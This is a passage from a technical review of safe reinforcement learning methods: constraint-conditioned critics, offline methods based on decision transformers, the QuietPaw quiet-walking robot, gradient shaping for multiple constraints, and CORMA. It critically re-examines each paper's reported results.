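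These results are good evidence that the factored critic helps. Yao and colleagues designed it to fill the gaps between training thresholds, but it seems to make the policy respond better to the limit in general, including at limits where the agent has plenty of data. If it only filled gaps, removing it should mainly hurt performance at new limits. Yet without it, the violation on Drone-Circle was 7.74 on the new limits and 8.67 overall, so the violation must have been even higher at the training limits of 20, 40 and 60. Car-Circle shows the same pattern.

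### Learning from recordings

Offline methods avoid the violations that CCPO incurs during training, and several of them also produce policies with an adjustable limit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat control as a prediction problem, and their method needs no critics or multipliers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, predicts the next action from the recent states and actions, the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. During training, the reward and cost targets are the totals that followed in the recorded data. In use, the operator sets both targets, and after each step the program subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred.

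An operator can ask for a reward that is impossible within the cost limit. Suppose the best recorded episode with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 70 at a cost of 8. If the operator asks for a reward of 90 at a cost of 10, the network might exceed the cost limit to get a higher reward. Liu and colleagues therefore add copies of the best safe episodes to the data and relabel them with impossible targets. In this example, they would add 20 to the reward targets and 2 to the cost targets. The network learns to imitate the best safe episode when it can't meet both targets.

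They tested this on five tasks with a cost limit of 10 and reported the *normalized cost*, which is the cost divided by the limit, so a value up to 1 is safe. The Constrained Decision Transformer averaged 0.72. When trained without the relabeled episodes, it averaged 1.54 and was unsafe on all five tasks. When Liu and colleagues varied the limit after training, the actual cost followed the limit and stayed below it, even for limits higher than any cost in the recordings.

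This test of adaptation is easier than CCPO's in one respect, because the data cover a wide range of costs instead of three training thresholds. Liu and colleagues made the recordings by running an online method while gradually raising its cost limit. This meant accepting constraint violations, although here they happened in a simulator. *CORMA* (2026), a method for several constraints, builds on the design.

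Zijian Guo, one of that paper's two lead authors, later worked on critics again at Boston University. The constraint-conditioned actor-critic of Guo et al. uses a generator to produce new state-action pairs and a classifier to flag those likely to exceed the remaining cost allowance. Training then raises the cost critic's predictions for the flagged pairs, which steers the policy away from them. This addresses a weakness of offline learning, where the critic can badly underestimate the cost of actions missing from the training data.

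Guo et al. also ran a harder test of new limits. They deleted every episode with a cost below a certain level from the recordings, then set the limit to half that level. Their method's normalized cost averaged 0.25 across the tasks, while the Constrained Decision Transformer's averaged 2.41. This test isolates limits stricter than anything in the data, which CCPO's averages can't do. The transformer imitates whole episodes, so it has little to imitate when no safe episode remains. A method with critics can combine safe stretches from episodes that were unsafe overall.

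In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) kept the transformer but changed how its targets are chosen. They found that its actual cost can be well above or below the requested cost, depending on the task. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL, adjusts the two targets after the transformer has been trained. It starts from a pair of targets known to be safe, tries nearby pairs in the real environment, and fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results. The model gives a range of plausible costs for each untried pair, and the method tries only pairs that it predicts, with high confidence, will stay within the limit.

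With a limit of 20, this method was the only one of seven to stay within it on all nine tasks. The ordinary Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded it on two. However, the method isn't zero-shot in the same sense as CCPO, because it needs trial runs to find good settings. Wachi and colleagues also acknowledge that a few unsafe runs may occur, since their guarantee is probabilistic and the statistical model may be inaccurate.

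In the same experiments, the method of Guo et al. exceeded the limit on five of the nine tasks, although it had been the only method that was safe on all nine tasks in Guo et al.'s own main test. The two sets of tasks differ, but on Hopper-Velocity, which is in both, the method's normalized cost was 0.32 in the earlier test and 1.79 in the later one. The later test also used a looser limit, 20 instead of 10, which one would expect to be easier to meet. Methods in this area tend to rank first in the papers that introduce them, so the rankings deserve less trust than the individual findings about why methods fail.

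Other researchers have approached the offline problem differently. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) adds a policy-switching layer to existing algorithms. *C2IQL* (Liu et al., 2025) trains a model to recover the total cost of an episode from the discounted cost, whereas CVPO used a fixed formula to relate the two.

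### A walking robot with a noise setting

The group applied the factored critic to a real robot in March 2025. In *QuietPaw*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 with an adjustable limit on footstep noise. The robot might need to walk softly in a hospital at night but could walk faster and louder in a warehouse.

The training took place in a simulator, which doesn't produce sound, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost from how hard and how fast the feet hit the ground and scaled it to between 0 and 1. The formula in the paper gives a lower cost for harder impacts, so its signs are probably reversed. Their plot shows the cost rising with both force and speed, as it should.

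The critic has the same structure as CCPO's, with 64 features that depend on the robot's state and 64 weights that depend on the limit. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy using a Lagrangian method with PPO, whereas CCPO uses variational inference. They ran 4,000 simulated environments in parallel, each with its own limit and multiplier, and averaged the policy's learning objective over all of them. Keeping a multiplier for every limit is practical in a fast simulator, and training took about five hours on one graphics card.

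The 4,000 limits were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every limit used later was very close to one the policy had trained with. QuietPaw therefore doesn't repeat CCPO's test of learning from three thresholds. There was also little reason to reduce training, since noisy steps in a simulator disturb no one.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the policy at eight limits and at target speeds from 0.5 to 2.25 meters per second. One baseline, plain conditioning, appends the limit to the policy's input. Another is a set of eight policies, each trained for one limit. The tracking error is the difference between the robot's target speed and its actual speed.

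| Method | Violation, even ground | Tracking error, even ground (m/s) | Violation, rough ground | Tracking error, rough ground (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuietPaw | 0.107 | 0.298 | 0.158 | 0.575 |
| Plain conditioning | 0.127 | 0.348 | 0.169 | 0.595 |
| Separate policy per limit | 0.013 | 0.659 | 0.039 | 0.874 |

QuietPaw was better than plain conditioning on both measures, but the differences in violation are small. On even ground the gap is 0.020, while the standard deviations are 0.018 and 0.027, with only three training runs per method. QuietPaw exceeded the limits, which average 0.425, by about a quarter of that average. CCPO kept much closer to its limits in 2023, although the tasks and costs are too different for a direct comparison.

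The separately trained policies complied with the limits far better, which shows that the limits were achievable, or very nearly so, if the robot did not have to match the target speed. These policies would rank first under the safety-first rule from the CCPO paper. Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize the trade-off between noise and speed, which is reasonable when the harm is a noisy footstep and not a collision. But this means their limit works more like a preference than a safety constraint.

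QuietPaw didn't have the best results at every speed, even on the trade-off between noise and tracking error. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off with *hypervolume*, which is larger when a method offers combinations of low noise and low tracking error. QuietPaw had the best average score and the best score at 1.5 meters per second and above. At 1.0 and 1.25 meters per second, it scored lower than both plain conditioning and a variant that repeats the limit ten times in the input. Those are ordinary walking speeds and probably matter most in a quiet building.

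In tests on the real Go2, Zhang and colleagues fixed a smartphone to the robot's back to record its footsteps and subtracted the background noise. Motion-capture cameras measured its speed. As the team turned up the noise-reduction setting, the sound level fell on both rubber and wooden floors, but the robot followed its target speed less closely. At 1.5 meters per second on rubber, QuietPaw reduced noise more than the two conditioned baselines, and all three were quieter than a policy trained without a noise limit.

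They report the decibel levels only as graphs. The axis runs from 52 to 68 decibels in the graph comparing floors and speeds, and from 58 to 70 in the graph comparing methods, so the reduction was at most about 16 decibels in the first and 12 in the second. A drop of 10 decibels sounds roughly half as loud to most people. The runs in both comparisons lasted only four to six seconds each.

The real robot's setting limits the simulated cost of foot impacts rather than the noise in decibels, and the same setting produced more noise on wood than on rubber. A hospital that wanted to keep the robot below 55 decibels would have to find the right setting for each floor by trial and error, or add a microphone and a program that adjusts the setting as the robot walks.

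## Several constraints at once: gradient shaping and what followed

CCPO and QuietPaw let an operator change a limit, but in both the limit applies to a single cost. A real car must avoid several kinds of harm. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must keep its lane, avoid collisions and stay above a minimum speed so that it doesn't hold up traffic. Suppose the car is drifting toward another car in the next lane. Steering back helps with both the lane and the collision, so two penalties push the policy the same way and may make it too cautious. Slowing down might also help the car keep its lane, but would take it below the minimum speed.

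Their method, gradient shaping (GradS), chooses which of these pushes to apply at each training step. It builds on the Lagrangian method, which subtracts weighted costs from the reward, rather than on CVPO. It trains for one fixed set of limits, so it doesn't offer the adjustable limits of CCPO.

### Redundant and conflicting constraints

The *gradient* of a cost is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the policy network, giving the direction of change that raises the cost fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. Yao and colleagues compare two constraints by the cosine similarity of their gradients:

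$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j)=\frac{\nabla J_{c_i}\cdot\nabla J_{c_j}}{\|\nabla J_{c_i}\|\,\|\nabla J_{c_j}\|}.$$

This similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two constraints are *redundant* if the similarity is at least $\kappa$, and *conflicting* if it is at most $-\sigma$. An engineer chooses both cutoffs. The labels depend on the current policy. For example, lane keeping and a minimum speed may conflict while the car takes bends too fast, and stop conflicting once it has learned to steer.

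Yao and colleagues concede that neither redundant nor conflicting constraints are a problem in principle, since averaging the gradients should lead to the best policy. Problems arise because the agent learns from data it gathers itself. Redundant constraints exaggerate the danger and make the agent overcautious. Conflicting ones can trap it near its starting behavior, because whichever way it moves, some constraint pushes it back. The multipliers should eventually correct the double counting, since each one falls when its cost is under the limit, but by then the agent may have stopped trying bold actions.

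### Four ways to weight the gradients

With $N$ constraints, the gradient that a Lagrangian method follows downhill is

$$\nabla J=-\nabla J_r+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\lambda_i\nabla J_{c_i}.$$

Each constraint has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$ and an extra weight $w_i$, which the methods set differently. The plain sum, which Yao and colleagues call "Vanilla", sets every $w_i$ to 1. Min-Max gives a weight of 1 to the constraint that exceeds its limit by the most and 0 to the others. CRPO gives a weight of 1 to one constraint picked at random.

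The original CRPO, published by Tengyu Xu and colleagues in 2021, has no multipliers. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) explains that it maximizes reward alone and turns to safety only when the policy breaks a constraint. Yao and colleagues changed it into a Lagrangian method for their comparison, so their "CRPO" results are for the random rule.

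GradS, the fourth rule, works as follows:

1. Shuffle the constraints and keep the gradient of the first.
2. Go through the rest in order. Keep a gradient only if it is neither redundant nor conflicting with any gradient already kept.
3. Pick one of the kept gradients at random.
4. Multiply it by the number kept divided by the total number of constraints, and use the result as the whole safety part of the update.

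Suppose constraints A and B are redundant and C is independent of both. GradS always keeps C, along with whichever of A and B comes first. It then picks each kept gradient half the time and multiplies it by 2/3. The expected weight is 1/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. In a plain sum, A and B together would count twice as much as C. GradS is meant to correct this, and here it gives them the same combined weight as C.

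If all three pairs are redundant or conflicting, GradS keeps only the first gradient and multiplies it by 1/3. Each constraint comes first a third of the time, so each has an expected weight of 1/9, and the average update points in the same direction as the plain sum of the gradients. Only the step size and the randomness differ, so any benefit has to come from those. A benefit is plausible, since random steps can carry a policy out of a place where opposing gradients cancel.

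In the car example, Yao and colleagues describe lane keeping as redundant with collision avoidance and conflicting with the minimum speed. If collision avoidance and the minimum speed are independent of each other, GradS keeps lane keeping only when it comes first, and the expected weights are 1/9 for lane keeping and 2/9 for each of the others. The constraint that is redundant or in conflict with both others therefore gets the least weight, however dangerous it is to break, because only the multipliers account for importance.

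As written, the filter also ignores whether a constraint is currently active. If the car is well clear of other traffic, the multiplier for the collision constraint may be zero. If that constraint comes first in the shuffle, the filter would still remove the lane-keeping constraint as redundant, and the collision constraint would then contribute nothing itself.

### The convergence bound

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared length of the constraint gradient that GradS uses, written here as $\nabla J_c^{G}$:

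$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla J_c^{G}\|^2\big]\le\frac{J_c(\theta_0)-J_c^*}{T\alpha}+G^2\big(\mathbb{E}[N_R]+\mathbb{E}[N_C]\big)+\frac{\alpha G^2L}{2}.$$

A short gradient means small changes to the policy can no longer reduce the cost by much. $T$ is the number of training steps, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. $J_c(\theta_0)-J_c^*$ is the gap between the starting cost and the lowest possible cost. $G$ is the maximum length of any constraint's gradient, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradients change. $N_R$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of redundant and conflicting constraints removed at a step.

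The first term shrinks with longer training, and the last shrinks with a smaller learning rate. The middle term, which neither change reduces, grows with every constraint removed. Yao and colleagues present it as a source of noise that helps the policy escape local optima, but an upper bound can't show that, because it only limits how large the gradient might remain.

The bound is also uninformative in the situation GradS was designed for, where there is usually a constraint to remove. If GradS removes one constraint per step on average, the middle term alone equals $G^2$. The squared length couldn't exceed $G^2$ anyway, because no single gradient is longer than $G$ and GradS only scales it down (leaving aside the multipliers, which the bound omits). The theorem also covers only the safety part of the update, not the reward.

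### Where GradS won and lost

Yao and colleagues tested GradS on two benchmarks with constraints that limit three behaviors: crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, going too fast, and going too slowly. The easier version of each task has the first two constraints, which are likely to be redundant, and the harder version adds the third, which is likely to conflict with the speed limit.

On the first benchmark, where a ball, a car and a drone had to circle, Yao and colleagues combined each weighting rule with four base algorithms (PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG). On the second, where a point robot and a car had to reach goals, they used only PPO. Every result is an average over five seeds and 20 episodes.

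The table gives the reward, then the normalized cost. When there are several constraints, the cost shown is for the worst one. The Circle results are averages over the four algorithms, recalculated from the individual results because several printed averages are wrong.

| Task and number of constraints | GradS | Plain sum | Random (CRPO) | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle, 2 | 250 / 1.10 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 |
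| Car-Circle, 2 | 217 / 1.11 | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 |
| Drone-Circle, 2 | 367 / 0.92 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 |
| Ball-Circle, 3 | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
| Car-Circle, 3 | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 |
| Point-Goal, 2 | 16.7 / 0.84 | 1.5 / 1.03 | 18.3 / 1.75 | 6.8 / 1.39 |
| Car-Goal, 2 | 30.6 / 1.11 | 0.2 / 1.12 | 31.4 / 1.03 | 2.7 / 1.20 |
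| Point-Goal, 3 | 18.1 / 1.04 | 7.3 / 0.85 | 19.1 / 1.68 | 1.4 / 1.19 |
| Car-Goal, 3 | 2.2 / 0.98 | −2.2 / 1.28 | 9.8 / 1.93 | −1.2 / 1.63 |

GradS did best on the three-constraint Circle tasks. On Car-Circle, the plain sum and Min-Max learned almost nothing and broke the limits, while the random rule earned slightly more reward than GradS at twice the cost. Results were similar on Drone-Circle with three constraints where, with PPO, GradS earned a reward of 416 at a normalized cost of 0.97, compared with 257 at 1.54 for the plain sum.

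With two constraints, the results are more mixed. On Ball-Circle, GradS exceeded the limits with all four algorithms, and the plain sum was slightly safer with 5% less reward. Min-Max did about as well as GradS there, but the paper obscures this by misprinting Min-Max's average reward as 201 instead of 251. The same error is in the conference version that Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024) published under the same title. On Car-Goal, the random rule beat GradS on both reward and cost, though by less than the variation between runs.

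GradS's reward on Car-Goal fell from 30.6 to 2.2 when the third constraint was added, so it stayed safe mostly by not doing the task. The paper reports a reward of 2.22 ± 5.20 for GradS and −2.22 ± 5.20 for the plain sum, which looks like a copying error.

The averages can also mislead. The plain sum's average cost of 2.05 on Car-Circle with two constraints is high mainly because of SAC, where the cost was 5.57 with a standard deviation of 12.24. With the other three algorithms, the plain sum's cost was between 0.61 and 1.03, though GradS still earned more reward with each of those three.

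It is less clear why GradS beat the random rule when there were only two constraints. GradS then picks one of the two at random, and halves its gradient if they are redundant or conflicting. So the update is the same as the random rule's, except that the push toward safety is sometimes half as strong. One would expect that to raise costs, if anything. Yet GradS's normalized cost on the two-constraint Circle tasks was about 0.9 to 1.1, against 1.8 to 2.2 for the random rule. Something besides the published weighting formula probably differs between them, such as how the modified CRPO updates its multipliers. The two rules came out nearly equal on Car-Goal, which is closer to what the formulas suggest.

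In a final test, Yao and colleagues added more and more constraints to Ball-Circle. GradS performed consistently, while the plain sum and Min-Max failed to learn safe policies and the random rule learned one that earned high reward but was unsafe. However, the new constraints had speed limits and boundary positions similar to the old ones, and GradS filters out such near-duplicates. A car with 20 unrelated traffic rules would be a harder test. Training would also be slower, since GradS needs a gradient for each constraint and compares them in pairs, and 20 constraints make 190 pairs. Yao and colleagues name this extra computation as the method's limitation.

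### Conflicts between reward and safety

GradS compares the constraints only with each other. Gu and colleagues applied the same kind of geometry to the conflict between reward and safety, in a method called PCRPO. When the direction that raises reward, $g_r$, and the direction that lowers cost, $g_c$, form an obtuse angle, they remove from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_r^+=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c,\qquad g_c^+=g_c-\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r .$$

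The update is the average of the two results. For example, let $g_r=(4,0)$ and $g_c=(-0.5,\,0.87)$, so the reward gradient is four times as large. Adding them gives $(3.5,\,0.87)$, which points away from $g_c$ and would raise the cost. Adding the projected versions gives about $(3,\,2.6)$, which makes an acute angle with both original gradients, so a small enough step improves both reward and safety.

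Gu and colleagues instead justify the projection by claiming that it always lengthens the combined gradient when the two conflict. It does in the example (4.0 against 3.6), but not in general. With a reward gradient of length 10, a cost gradient of length 1 and an angle of 150 degrees, the projected sum is shorter (5.4 against 9.1), so the acute angles are a better argument for the projection.

They also put a band of slack around the safety cost limit to stop training from flipping between reward and safety. With a limit of 40 and a slack of 20 on each side, the method would optimize only safety when the cost is above 60, only reward when it is below 20, and both in between. In experiments on two simulated robots, PCRPO earned more reward at lower cost than the original CRPO. In that comparison, though, they started optimizing for safety only after 640,000 steps, so the results are little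 evidence of how safe the method is early in training.

In November 2026, Hao, Liu and Xu developed the projection further in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. Their method, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), is unrelated to the group's constraint-conditioned CCPO.

The cone-constrained method merges all the constraints into a single signal $s(x)$, which is 0 if state $x$ satisfies every constraint and approaches 1 as violations grow. A critic then learns the long-term risk $F$, where $x'$ is the next state:

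$$F(x)=s(x)+\gamma\,(1-s(x))\,\mathbb{E}[F(x')].$$

A state's risk is zero only if the policy never breaks a constraint from that state onward. This is much stricter than keeping an average cost under a limit. When reducing risk conflicts with earning reward, the method projects the two gradients as PCRPO does, but weights them so that the larger one can't dominate. Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, every such update raises the reward and lowers the risk.

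They compared the method with PCRPO and six other constrained methods on four tasks. On Car-Goal, the method had a violation rate of 0.48%, compared with 11.9% for PCRPO, and earned more reward (28.6 against 24.9). It had the lowest violation rate on three tasks and was close to the lowest on the fourth. On Racecar-Goal, PCRPO earned more reward (15.2 against 13.9) but had a higher violation rate (6.6% against 4.5%). Some of the other baselines, such as CPO, are designed to keep an average cost below a limit, so their high violation rates may partly reflect a different goal.

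Hao and colleagues' method solves a different problem from GradS, and they didn't compare the two. Their method merges the constraints into one combined risk, which hides conflicts between them. The combined risk can fall while one of the constraints gets worse, and the guarantee covers only the combined risk.

### Changing several limits together

A car with several constraints may also need to change their limits, such as tightening the speed limit and relaxing the minimum speed in fog. *CORMA* (October 2026) combines this problem with the one GradS addresses. It learns from recordings and uses the same three kinds of cost as GradS, along with its normalized cost.

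The obvious starting point is the Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a target reward and a remaining cost allowance. When given one allowance per constraint, it was unsafe on all nine three-constraint tasks with new combinations of limits, and its normalized cost averaged 1.85.

The new combinations differed from those in the data by at most 5%, as a root-mean-square average over the constraints. Such a small change can't by itself account for costs 85% over the limit. The adapted transformer was already unsafe in the paper's main test. On the eight three-constraint tasks included in both tests, its normalized cost averaged 1.44 in the main test and 1.89 with new combinations. Much of the excess cost therefore seems to come from having several constraints, and changing the limits increases it.

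*CORMA* addresses this by choosing a more realistic target reward. Each constraint has its own network, called an expert, which predicts how much reward is still achievable within that constraint's remaining allowance. Each prediction is a normal distribution. Another network, the router, sets each expert's weight in the current state, and the method multiplies the weighted distributions together. If one expert predicts 60 ± 5, another predicts 80 ± 20 and both have equal weight, the combined prediction centers on about 61. Multiplication favors the more certain expert, which isn't necessarily the one with the stricter constraint, so the router has to learn when to give the stricter constraint's expert more weight.

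The method draws a target reward from the combined distribution and passes it to the network that picks the action. That network is a Mamba model, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of its input, while a transformer's grows with the square of the length. Mamba took 0.005 seconds to choose an action, compared with 0.008 for the transformer.

| Method, new combinations of limits | Average reward | Average normalized cost | Safe tasks out of 9 |
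|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 85.2 | 1.85 | 0 |
| Mamba without experts | 82.1 | 1.48 | 2 |
| Transformer with experts | 81.9 | 1.20 | 3 |
| CORMA (Mamba with experts) | 82.4 | 0.97 | 9 |

Both changes helped, and the experts helped more. In another test, the researchers removed every recording that satisfied all the limits at once, so the method had to combine safe stretches from different recordings. CORMA was still safe on all 12 tasks, with an average normalized cost of 0.97, while the Constrained Decision Transformer averaged 1.52.

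Under familiar limits, CORMA met the limits in 26 of 30 cases. All four failures were among the 15 cases with three constraints, and the worst normalized cost was 1.09. Oddly, the method failed on some combinations it had data for but on none of the nine tasks with new combinations, although each of those nine results is a single figure that could average over several combinations.

The range of new limits was also narrow. Even the shifts that *CORMA* labels "severe" are at most 15%, and the paper reports those only for Drone-Circle. The group tested its CCPO at half the strictest training limit, though with only one constraint.
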